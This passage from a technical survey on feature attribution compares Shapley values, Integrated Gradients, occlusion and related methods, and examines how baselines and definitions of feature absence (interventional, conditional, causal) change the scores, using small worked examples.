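Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the symmetry argument with affine scale invariance, which requires scores to stay the same when the units change. For example, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius should not change the scores if we convert the input, the baseline and the model together. When every feature differs between the baseline and the input, we can rescale the features so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. Symmetry makes the path straight in these units, and affine scale invariance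 then makes it straight in the original units too.

The Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, so this theorem still needs the restriction to a single path. Their other characterisations do without it:

| Distinctive axiom | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, scores with a zero baseline are proportional to the inputs | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
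| Symmetric monotonicity: a feature with a larger slope everywhere between baseline and input gets at least as large a score per unit of change, even when we compare different features in different models | Completeness, linearity, null player |
| Products of powers: a term such as x1¹⁰⁰ × x2 splits in proportion to the exponents | For smooth functions, the scores of ever closer Taylor approximations approach the scores of the function |

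Most of these ideas come from economics, where the Aumann-Shapley value has had axiomatic characterisations since at least 1982.

Completeness, affine scale invariance and proportionality together determine the scores for the two-feature network. If we measure x1 in units half as large, its value at the input becomes 2, and the output depends only on the sum of the two features. Proportionality then requires scores in the ratio 2 to 1, and completeness fixes their sum, so the scores are (1, 0.5). Anyone who prefers the Shapley value's (1.25, 0.25) has to reject one of these three axioms, and proportionality is the obvious candidate.

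The usual argument for proportionality is that if a return depends only on the total invested, someone who invests twice as much should get twice as much back. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. In the two-feature network, x1 alone produces 1 and x2 alone produces nothing, and a user who cares about removing features has good reason to want the scores to reflect that difference. Under the axiom they can't, because a unit of x2 must get the same credit as any other unit that adds the same amount to the sum.

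Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that a single best method is "unlikely". They recommend using the distinctive axioms as a guide to when Integrated Gradients is preferable. This claim is more modest and better supported than the original one.

### How much the baseline and path matter

None of these theorems determines the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the output is close to zero, so that the scores can explain the output itself, but many baselines meet this condition. In the two-feature network, the output is zero at both (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), but moving the baseline from the first point to the second changes the scores from (1, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.75). The Shapley value also becomes (0.75, 0.75), so the two methods agree at this baseline.

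"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" says that a baseline should contain no signal. A picture of a microscope could be altered very slightly until its score for "elephant" is zero, but if it were used as the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope. For images, both a black picture and random noise meet the requirement. The paper notes that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, which is a reason based on how plausible the attributions look.

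With a black baseline, black pixels also score zero, even if the network relies on them. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. Some users average the scores from a black and a white baseline, and others average over baselines drawn from the training images. Averaging removes this problem, but the scores then account for the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output for the baselines, which need not be close to zero.

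Other researchers change the path. One variant starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Sarpong and Commey also list paths from a generative model. All these paths satisfy completeness, so we can't tell which is best by checking the total.

The straight line can also make scores jump. For max(x1, x2) with a zero baseline and the input (1.01, 1), x1 gets the entire output because it is larger all along the line, so the scores are (1.01, 0). For the input (1, 1.01), they are (0, 1.01). This small change in the input leaves the output the same but moves all the credit to the other feature. The Shapley value changes only from (0.51, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.51). Lundstrom and colleagues proved that such jumps can't occur if the gradient changes at a limited rate, but networks with ReLUs don't meet that condition.

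### Choosing between them

The Shapley value is the more natural choice when each feature is either present or absent, like a word in a sentence or a guarantor on a loan application. It also works for models without useful gradients, such as decision trees. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and Integrated Gradients would give every feature a score of zero.

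Integrated Gradients is more natural when features are quantities that can change gradually and the user can compute gradients. It takes little computation, which is a strong practical reason to use it on large images. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the Shapley value causes errors by mixing parts of the input with parts of the baseline, since a network may never have seen such combinations in training. Integrated Gradients avoids these mixtures, but the inputs along its path are dimmed photographs or, for text, lists of numbers that correspond to no word.

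## What do the older methods have in common?

Some researchers have looked for a single description that fits all the attribution methods already in use, rather than deriving a method from axioms, as in the uniqueness theorems. Two of these attempts cover far more methods than the six in the SHAP paper.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, noticed that many methods simulate the removal of features and measure what changes. They describe 26 of them by three choices:

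- Removal: what the model receives in place of the missing features.
- Behaviour: which quantity to record, such as the prediction or its error.
- Summary: how to turn the results for different coalitions into an explanation, usually one score per feature.

The first two choices define the value function v(S), and the third is a rule for turning v into scores.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
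|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set the feature to zero | Prediction | Drop in v when only that feature leaves |
| LIME for images | Set it to a default, such as grey | Prediction | Weights of a fitted linear model |
| LIME for tables | Draw a different value at random | Prediction | Weights of a fitted linear model |
| SHAP | Average over values that fit the remaining features | Prediction | Shapley value |
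| KernelSHAP | Average over values from the data, whatever the remaining features are | Prediction | Shapley value |

Listing the choices behind a method can expose oddities in it. When LIME removes a categorical feature from tabular data, it draws a replacement from every value except the original. If the feature can only be "yes" or "no", a missing "yes" always becomes "no", so the replacement reveals the original value. Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the feature.

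All the methods in the table record the prediction, but others record its error, which can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose the correct output for the two-feature network's input is 1, and let v be minus the squared error. Then v is −1 with neither feature, 0 with only x1, −1 with only x2 and −0.25 with both. The Shapley values of x1 and x2 change from (1.25, 0.25) to (0.875, −0.125). The score for x2 becomes negative because adding x2 to x1 raises the output from the correct value of 1 to 1.5.

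The choice of summary matters just as much. The RISE method scores each feature by the average output over random coalitions that contain it, which gives (1.25, 0.75) for the two-feature network. Covert and colleagues point out that this resembles the Banzhaf value but leaves out the coalitions without the feature. As a result, a feature that has no effect on the output receives the average output as its score instead of zero.

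They also found that LIME's regression can reproduce several other summaries. If there is no penalty, the result depends on which coalitions count:

| Coalitions that count | Resulting scores | Two-feature network |
|---|---|---|
| The full input and those missing one feature, equally | Occlusion | (1.5, 0.5) |
| The empty coalition and single features, equally | Each feature's effect alone | (1, 0) |
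| All coalitions, equally | Banzhaf value | (1.25, 0.25) |
| All coalitions, with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley value | (1.25, 0.25) |

It was therefore no coincidence that LIME matched occlusion on this network when we left out the variation with both features absent.

Because the three choices are independent, researchers can change one at a time. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices, then compared them. Users can also work out why two methods disagree. Prediction Difference Analysis, a variant of occlusion, in principle removes features in the same way as SHAP and records the same behaviour, so if both are calculated exactly, any difference in their scores comes from how they summarize the results.

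Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value as a summary because it divides the whole output and accounts for interactions. But they acknowledge that the Banzhaf value has 2-efficiency, which means that if two players merge into one, the merged player receives the sum of their scores. In a three-player game whose value is 1 only if all three join, each player has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and merging two of them gives a player with 1/2. The same two players' Shapley values add up to 2/3, but the merged player gets only 1/2. Someone who may later combine neighbouring pixels could reasonably prefer the Banzhaf value.

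The framework leaves out methods that don't remove features, such as LRP and Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey cover them by adding more choices, including the path from the baseline and the quantity a method conserves as it works back through the layers.

### Sharing out effects

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, bring both kinds of method into one formula. They start with a Taylor expansion around the baseline, which writes a smooth function as a sum of terms. Each term is a number times powers of some of the features' changes from the baseline. The terms that contain only feature j add up to its independent effect, ψ(j). The terms that contain exactly the features in a set S add up to their interaction effect, J(S). Every score then has the form

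a_i = Σ_j w_ij ψ(j) + Σ_S w_iS J(S)

where S runs over all sets of two or more features, and the weights determine how much of each effect feature i receives.

One example is a network that recognises study rooms by computing 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each feature is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 otherwise. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects have an interaction effect of 2. The Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3 and the other two objects 2/3 each. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the other two 2 each, for a total of 9.

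Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals the interaction dividend of S. When a feature is set to its baseline, every term that contains it becomes zero. So v(S), measured from the baseline output, is the sum of the effects of all subsets of S. We defined the dividends by this same sum.

This lets us calculate the effects from the network's outputs alone, without derivatives. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that Taylor expansions do not apply to ReLU networks. For example, the two-feature network is flat around the baseline (0, 0), so an expansion there would give an output of zero everywhere. They suggest studying a smooth approximation of ReLU instead, but if the approximation is close, the Taylor series for this network does not converge at the input (1, 1). The dividends (1 for x1, 0 for x2 and 0.5 for the pair) do not depend on the series converging.

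*A Unifying Framework to the Analysis of Interaction Methods using Synergy Functions*, by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), likewise describes methods by how they distribute interactions. It splits the model into functions of different sets of features, which doesn't require a Taylor expansion. Applied to the two-feature network, this approach shows what each method does with the disputed 0.5:

| Method | Part of the 0.5 for x1 | Part for x2 | Scores |
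|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature's effect alone | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | (1.25, 0.25) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |

### Why occlusion overcounts

Removing a feature also removes every interaction it belongs to, so its occlusion score is the sum of the dividends of all the coalitions that contain it. An interaction between two features counts twice in the total of all the scores, and one between three features counts three times. The scores add up to 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 in the two-feature network and 3 + 3 × 2 = 9 in the study-room example.

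Occlusion can also give too little credit, because dividends can be negative. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), each feature has a dividend of 1 and the pair has a dividend of −1. Occlusion counts the pair's dividend twice, once for each feature, so both features score zero.

### Three principles and their verdicts

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging whether a method shares out the effects faithfully:

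- Low approximation error: the scores should account for almost all the terms of the expansion.
- No allocation to unrelated features: an independent effect should go only to its own feature, and an interaction effect only to the features that take part in it.
- Complete allocation: the parts of each effect that the features receive should add up to the whole effect.

Six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three: the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Deep SHAP, and DeepLIFT with either its Rescale or its RevealCancel rule. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines, and RevealCancel handles positive and negative contributions separately. The other eight fail:

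| Methods | Principle they violate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM | Low approximation error | They use only first-order terms |
| LRP-αβ, deep Taylor decomposition | No allocation to unrelated features | Features that raise a unit's input can receive effects of features that lower it |
| Occlusion of single features, Prediction Difference Analysis | Complete allocation | Every member of an interaction receives all of it |
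| Occlusion of patches | No allocation to unrelated features; complete allocation | Every pixel receives the effects of the whole patch |

For methods that work back through the layers, some of these results are proved only for one layer at a time, and a method can pass for each layer but fail for the whole network. Deep SHAP supposedly splits every interaction equally, but for x1 × x2 × x3 it can give one feature half the credit, depending on the order of multiplication.

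Another problem is that Deng and colleagues list gradient times input as satisfying complete allocation. They define the effects by derivatives at the baseline, but the method uses the gradient at the input. For x1 × x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, it gives (1, 1), which counts the pair's effect twice, as occlusion does.

The experiments provide limited support for the formula. For seven methods, the average error between the predicted and actual scores was below 3% on a small network trained to recognise digits. But the network used sigmoids instead of ReLUs, and the baseline was the input with random noise added, so the result is weak evidence about ReLU networks with a distant baseline such as a black image.

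### Is the ranking independent evidence for Shapley values?

The three principles are close to Shapley's axioms. Low approximation error and complete allocation together amount to completeness, applied to each effect separately. The rule about unrelated features likewise applies the null player axiom to each effect. Additivity permits treating the effects separately and adding up the results. Only symmetry is missing, and if we add it by requiring the members of each interaction to receive equal shares, the Shapley value is the only method left.

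Unsurprisingly, then, the six successful methods are all related to the Shapley value. Integrated Gradients is the Aumann-Shapley value, and Expected Gradients averages these values. Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values layer by layer. RevealCancel calculates the Shapley value of a game between a unit's positive and negative contributions, then divides each group's share among its members. Even DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients for a single ReLU. The ranking shows which methods share most of Shapley's assumptions, but it isn't evidence that those assumptions are right.

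The principles don't settle the original dispute either, because any division of the 0.5 between x1 and x2 satisfies them, including giving it all to x1. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying the principles does not make a method ideal.

In their 2025 survey, Deng and colleagues suggest that a method is more likely to be sound if it fits more of the unifying frameworks, though this does not guarantee that it is faithful. The Shapley value fits five of the seven frameworks they list, and Integrated Gradients fits four. But fitting more frameworks is weak evidence even for soundness, because the frameworks overlap and several of their designers set out to include the Shapley value. Fitting a framework can also be easy. In the two-feature network, we can choose weights that make any pair of scores a weighted sum of the effects 1 and 0.5.

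These frameworks usefully replace a vague disagreement about importance with a specific one, such as which features should receive the 0.5. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) does this with functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that splits a function into separate effects and interactions. The paper distinguishes pure, partial and full effects, which include progressively more of the interactions. For the two-feature network with a fixed baseline, these are (1, 0), (1.25, 0.25) and (1.5, 0.5). Occlusion can then be understood as a measure of full effects rather than a failed attempt at Shapley values, and users can choose the quantity they need.

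### Starting from other first principles

Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that completeness and the null player axiom are too restrictive. They prove that for smooth models, any linear method with these two properties gives gradient times input plus a remainder. If the method is also continuous, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. They suggest that all such methods may therefore share the weaknesses of gradient times input.

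This argument is weak for deep networks because the limit grows with the number of features, and smoothing the kinks of a ReLU network makes the curvature very large. In the two-feature network, gradient times input gives (0, 0), so the Shapley values and the Integrated Gradients scores come entirely from the remainder.

Their alternative keeps only linearity and starts with the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With two features, x1 scores zero if it lies outside the box's range for that feature. Otherwise, its score is the length of the box's range for x2. The reasoning is that if the box covers almost every value of x2, then x1 largely decides whether the input is inside. A weighted sum of small boxes can approximate any continuous function, so linearity extends these scores to other models. If each feature ranges from 0 to 1, x1 receives

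a_1 = ∫₀¹ f(x1, y) dy

This is the average output when x1 keeps its value and the other feature varies. For the two-feature network, the scores are about (1.38, 0.94), which add up to 2.31. As with RISE, a feature that the model ignores scores the average output, which seems a serious drawback of dropping the null player axiom. Scoring the boxes differently gives other methods, including several existing ones. This makes the approach flexible, but the user still has to decide what a score should mean for a box.

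Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, also starts from linearity and continuity. He proves that if a method has these properties and its scores are additive, each feature's score can be written as a weighted integral of contributions. This covers SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, but excludes standard Grad-CAM because its final ReLU is not linear. The theorem does not determine the weights. Fanale's own method combines coalitions with paths, and it makes the opposite error to occlusion. With Shapley weights, and for functions that are linear in each feature separately, it gives an interaction between d features only 1/d of its true value. For example, the scores for x1 × x2 at (1, 1) add up to 1/2 instead of 1. Fanale derives the exact size of this shortfall, so users know how much is missing.

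*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) keeps completeness and linearity but argues that symmetry and the null player axiom suit images badly, because neighbouring pixels can absorb a pixel's influence. It replaces both with versions for groups of features, which single out the Owen value. The Owen value is like the Shapley value, except that the members of each group join one after another, with no outsiders in between. Suppose a network outputs 1 if three pixels are all present and 0 otherwise, and that the first two pixels form one region and the third forms another. The Shapley value gives each pixel 1/3, whereas the Owen value gives each region 1/2, so the pixels receive 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

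The case against the null player axiom is unconvincing, because a pixel that matters only when its neighbours are absent is not a null player, and the Owen value still gives true null players zero. The case against symmetry is stronger, since people usually see an image as objects rather than separate pixels. But grouping pixels into regions makes the scores depend on the choice of regions, which the axioms do not determine.

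## What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

Every Shapley calculation so far has used the network's output with some of the features missing. In a cooperative game, a player can be absent by not taking part. As Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, a network has no such state. A network built for two numbers can't run on one, so somebody has to decide what to put in place of the missing number. Shapley's axioms don't settle this choice, because they start from a value function that already exists. Each way of filling the gap defines a different game and usually gives different scores.

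Training a separate model for each coalition of features, as statisticians did with regressions, avoids the problem. But with n features, the scores then describe 2ⁿ models instead of the one in use.

### Three ways to fill the gap

Let x_S be the input's values for the features in coalition S, and let X be a row drawn at random from the data. Most Shapley-based methods use one of these value functions, measured from the value of the empty coalition:

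| Name | v(S) | What replaces an absent feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, x′ for the rest) | Its value in one chosen reference input |
| Interventional | Average of f(x_S, X for the rest) | Its value in a random row, whatever the present features are |
| Conditional | Average of f(X) given X_S = x_S | Its value in a random row that matches the present features |

Changing the baseline changes the Shapley values in the two-feature network. With the baseline at (0, 0), the values for the input (1, 1) were (1.25, 0.25). If we move the baseline to (0.5, 0.5), the output is 0.5 with both features absent, 1.5 with only x1 present, 1 with only x2 present, and 1.5 with both. x1 then contributes 1 if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, while x2 contributes 0.5 if first and 0 if second. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.75, 0.25).

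The score of x2 is the same as before, although adding x2 now raises the output only when x1 is absent, whereas with the old baseline it did so only when x1 was present. The pair's interaction dividend has changed from 0.5 to −0.5, so even whether two features reinforce or duplicate each other depends on the baseline.

The interventional version's scores are the average of the fixed-baseline scores over all the rows that could serve as the baseline.

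Janzing and colleagues give a small example that separates the interventional and conditional versions. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it never reads x2. In the data, x2 is always an exact copy of x1, and both are equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1), the coalitions have these values:

| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x1 | 1 | 1 |
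| Only x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The two versions differ in the third row, where only x2 is present. The interventional version draws x1 independently of x2, so the average output stays at 0.5. The conditional version uses only data rows where x2 is 1, and x1 is also 1 in those rows, so knowing x2 gives the same average output as knowing x1. The conditional version therefore gives x2 half the credit, even though the model never uses it.

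Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only if the features are independent. In most real data they are not. Suppose the two-feature network's data are half (0, 0) and half (1, 1). The interventional scores for (1, 1) are then (0.625, 0.125), and the conditional scores are (0.375, 0.375). The conditional scores do not reflect the larger weight of x1, because each feature determines the other. But to get the interventional scores, we had to run the network on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

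Even "drawing from the data" can mean either taking all the absent features from the same row or drawing each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice changes the scores for the product x1 × x2 with the same two kinds of row. At (1, 1), each feature scores 0.25 if we draw whole rows, because the average output is 0.5, and 0.375 if we draw each feature separately, because the average output is then 0.25.

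### Many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem can't justify any particular one of these methods. They direct most of their criticism at the conditional version.

Conditional averages need matching rows in the data, which may not exist. Suppose each value in the input, such as a blood measurement with several decimals, appears in no other row. Any single feature then identifies the row, so the first feature added gets the entire difference from the average output and the rest get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model computes.

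Sundararajan and Najmi computed conditional scores for a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model gave seven of the features a weight of zero, but all seven received nonzero scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten scores identical. Accepting rows that are close to the input, instead of only exact matches, avoids this, but then the scores depend on how close a row must be.

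A feature's conditional score can also fall when increasing that feature raises the output. Suppose the model is 100x + y and the data have three equally likely (x, y) rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 increases the output from 100 to 101, but the score of y falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. In these data y is 0 only when x is 1, so y = 0 indicates a high output even though the model gives y a positive weight.

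Their further claim, that conditional scores violate linearity, is less convincing. They explain each of two models using only the feature that model uses, then explain the sum of the models using both features. If we use the same list of features throughout, the conditional scores for the two models add up exactly to the scores for their sum.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline. They proved that, apart from technical conditions, the fixed-baseline Shapley value is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry, the null player axiom, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature must not lower its score. Integrated Gradients violates this axiom. For min(x1, x2) with a zero baseline and x2 = 1, raising x1 from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers its Integrated Gradients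 score from 0.9 to 0 but raises its Shapley value from 0.45 to 0.5.

For explaining models, this result is stronger than Shapley's own theorem, because its axioms apply to the model itself and not just to a table of coalition values. But it assumes the baseline has already been chosen.

Sundararajan and Najmi see that freedom as partly an advantage. A rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so the explanation could use a baseline of the same age. Age would then score zero, and only things the applicant could change would get credit. But in many cases no baseline is obviously right, and the two-feature network shows that the scores can change with the baseline.

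### Setting an input and observing it

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version using the distinction in causal inference between observing a value and setting it. A low barometer reading is a reason to expect rain, but not if we pushed the needle down by hand. Conditional averages describe what we can expect after observing a value, and interventional averages describe what happens after we set it.

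Some researchers argue that an attribution should measure the effect of setting a model's inputs. We can change a number that goes into the model without changing the person it describes, and the model's inputs don't cause each other. On this view, when we set some inputs, we should draw the others as they normally occur, without adjusting them to match the values we set. This argument has a major practical advantage because it doesn't require knowing how the features affect one another in the world.

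According to Janzing and colleagues, the independent draws that Lundberg and Lee used to approximate SHAP's conditional averages already gave the right quantity, and the researchers who tried to bring the software closer to its official definition were making it worse.

A feature that the model ignores can get credit without violating the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game, not to the model. In the conditional game for f = x1, adding x2 to the empty coalition raises the value from 0.5 to 1, so x2 is not a null player there. Shapley's theorem still holds, but most users wrongly think it guarantees zero credit for any feature the model ignores.

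Janzing and colleagues tested both kinds of score on linear models, but their experiments add little to this argument. They measured errors against each feature's weight times its difference from the average, and the interventional scores were much closer. However, for a linear model, that product is the interventional Shapley value, so a defender of conditional scores would reject it as the standard.

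The interventional version can combine feature values that don't belong together. If a coalition includes age but not job, the method might keep an age of four and draw the job of surgeon. The network will produce an output for this combination, but nothing in its training ensures that the output is sensible.

### Staying near the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object to splicing one row into another because the result usually lies outside the data manifold, the region of the input space where realistic inputs lie. With handwritten digits, splicing scatters some pixels of one digit among the pixels of another. Frye and colleagues found that the interventional scores for a digit classifier depended mainly on coalitions containing most of the original pixels, because the network's output on heavily spliced images was not very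 informative. With conditional averages, much smaller coalitions were informative.

They also point out that the data can't distinguish between models that differ only outside the manifold. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the models x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 give the same output for every row that occurs. Their interventional scores at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), but their conditional scores are all (0.25, 0.25).

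This leaves the interventional version open to manipulation. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when only the person's sex changed. The new network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, but its interventional score for sex, averaged over the data, dropped to zero. Conditional scores were similar for both networks.

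Frye and colleagues treat the zero as a failure because a company could use this trick to hide a biased model, but it seems fairer to call it a correct answer that is easy to misread. The new network does ignore the input for sex. It may still treat men and women differently by relying on other inputs that correlate with sex, and the interventional score doesn't rule that out. Conditional scores have the converse problem of giving credit to inputs the model ignores. If the moving company in Datta and colleagues' example judged applicants only by whether they could lift heavy weights, gender would still get a nonzero conditional score, because it helps predict who can lift them.

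Frye and colleagues' most convincing experiment concerns outliers. They generated rows of 20 numbers. In a normal row, all 20 were close to 0 or all 20 were close to 1. In one row out of a hundred, the first five were close to one of these values and the rest were close to the other. They trained a model that identified these outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. About a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two thirds when it had the most. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The interventional version does worse because it can splice part of a row of zeros into a row of ones, which creates an outlier. This task is unusually hard for the interventional version because the model is trained to detect unusual combinations, but fraud detection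 is a similar task.

Conditional scores also have a clear meaning when the model's output is the true probability of some outcome. Then v(S) is the probability of that outcome given only the features in S, and each score measures how informative a feature is about the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this on a model that predicts whether people have taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. Averaged over the data, the conditional scores matched those from training a separate model for each of the 1,024 coalitions. TreeSHAP's scores roughly followed the interventional ones instead, so the version they tested is not a substitute for computing the conditional scores.

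The conditional averages, however, have to be learned. Frye and colleagues tried a generative network, which fills in the missing features with realistic values, and a surrogate network, which takes a partial input and predicts the original model's output. The surrogate was more accurate on all four datasets, but it has to be retrained for every model. With either approach, the explanation of one network depends on a second network with its own errors.

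### Explaining the model or the world

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), a group that includes both designers of SHAP, think the two camps want different things. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, they recommend interventional scores for understanding a particular model and conditional scores for understanding the process that produced the data, and they illustrate each case with an experiment.

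In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict who would default on a loan, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because the model is linear apart from its final S-shaped curve, and a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature is set to its average. Still, the result shows a risk of using the conditional ranking, which might lead an applicant to change something the bank's model doesn't use.

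In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on only 40 of them, chosen at random. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group. If the lasso keeps the wrong gene, interventional scores credit that gene because the model uses it. Conditional scores spread the credit over the whole group, and they ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top than interventional scores did.

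Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads its weights over correlated features. With that model, interventional scores recovered the genes about as well as the conditional scores had. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. For scientific discovery, then, it may be better to choose a suitable model than to redefine absence.

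Conditional scores also depend on which features appear in the explanation. Using data from 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from four features, including waist circumference but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received a share of the credit and the other scores shrank, although the model had not changed. They suggest this could help detect bias, because an auditor can include a sensitive feature that the designers left out. They add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also do this.

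This division of labour is sensible, and it settles much of the dispute for anyone who wants scores to be faithful to the model. A nonzero score for x2 in the model f = x1 reflects the data, not what the model computes. But a narrower form of Frye and colleagues' objection still holds, because an interventional score, though faithful to the model, may reflect behaviour that no real input will trigger.

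How absence is defined also affects how people judge an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions with different definitions on fraud analysts and other reviewers. Participants found the explanations clearest when the software drew a value for each absent feature separately, which ignores every connection between features. They found a baseline of zero the most confusing. Conditional scores raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by more than half compared with no explanation, the largest increase of any version.

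### Bringing in causes

Neither interventional nor conditional scores fully account for which features cause which, something many users care about. Suppose education raises income and a bank's model uses both. Interventional scores credit education only for its direct use in the model, not for the income it led to. Conditional scores give education some credit for that income, but they also credit income for what it reveals about education, so income shares the credit for the influence of its cause.

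*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a diagram of which features cause which. When a feature is present, we imagine setting its value in the world and letting its effects follow, while its causes stay as they were. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) keeps the conditional averages but adds features only in orders that put causes before their effects. This drops the symmetry axiom, on the grounds that a cause and its effect don't play interchangeable roles.

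We can compare all four versions on the model f = x1 with x2 as its exact copy:

| Version | If x1 causes x2 | If x2 causes x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Causal | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Asymmetric | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |

If x2 is only a consequence of x1, both causal variants give x2 no credit, which seems right. If x2 is the cause of x1, the asymmetric version gives x2 all the credit, although the model uses only x1. Someone tracing an outcome to its origin might accept that, but someone debugging the model would not.

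Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, find faults in both variants. The asymmetric version always adds a cause before its effects, so the cause gets no credit for what it adds once they are present. The causal version can set an effect to its observed value while its cause takes values that would be unlikely to produce it. Their method treats the diagram's arrows, rather than the features, as the players, so a feature can be present in its direct influence on the output but absent from its influence on another feature. They show that only their method satisfies four properties, which they selected for the purpose.

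All these variants need a correct causal diagram. The table shows that reversing a single arrow can move the entire score from one feature to the other, and we often can't determine an arrow's direction from data alone. It's also unclear what such a diagram would mean for the pixels of a photograph.

### Masking images and text

Attribution methods for images usually replace the absent pixels with something else, such as a black square or a blurred patch. The network still processes the replacement as part of its input. A black square introduces edges, and a blurred patch still shows roughly what was there.

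Ren and colleagues tried to measure how well different kinds of masking remove information, using the interaction dividends of groups of image patches. If a bird's forehead, eyes and beak together raise the output, properly removing the forehead should eliminate that whole joint effect and create no new ones. They masked random patches, added up the sizes of all the dividends in the masked image, subtracted the total for an image of pure noise, and divided by the total for the original image. A result near 0 means the masking worked. They used 20 handwritten digits and 20 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

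| Masking | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Filling patches of a digit with zeros left more interaction than the original image had. Conditional filling was the most consistent existing method, but it still left much of the interaction in place. With only 40 images, the exact figures are unreliable, but the results suggest that no standard masking method can be assumed to work.

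The last row is Ren and colleagues' own proposal to learn the baseline that makes the explanation simplest. They illustrate it with the function (x1 − 2)(x2 − 3) at the input (3, 4), where the output is 1. With the baseline (2, 3), the function consists of a single interaction, and each feature scores 0.5. With the baseline (1, 1), it splits into a constant of 2, separate effects of −4 and −3, and an interaction of 6, and the scores become (−1, 0). Both sets of scores are correct Shapley values, but the first is much easier to relate to the formula.

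Simplicity is a reasonable tie-breaker but a shaky definition of absence. The simplest baseline for any single input is the input itself, because it leaves no effects and every feature scores zero. Fitting one baseline to many inputs reduces this risk. The good results in the last row are also unsurprising, since the method learns its baselines by reducing much the same quantity that the test measures. On the census data, part of Ren and colleagues' case was another appeal to plausibility. Occupation came out ahead of marital status, which they found "somewhat consistent with our life experience".

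Their comparison of masking methods covers only images, and masking text raises other problems. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the score for "not" compares two real sentences. Deleting "film" and "good" leaves the fragment "The was not", in which "was" and "not" have moved to new positions.

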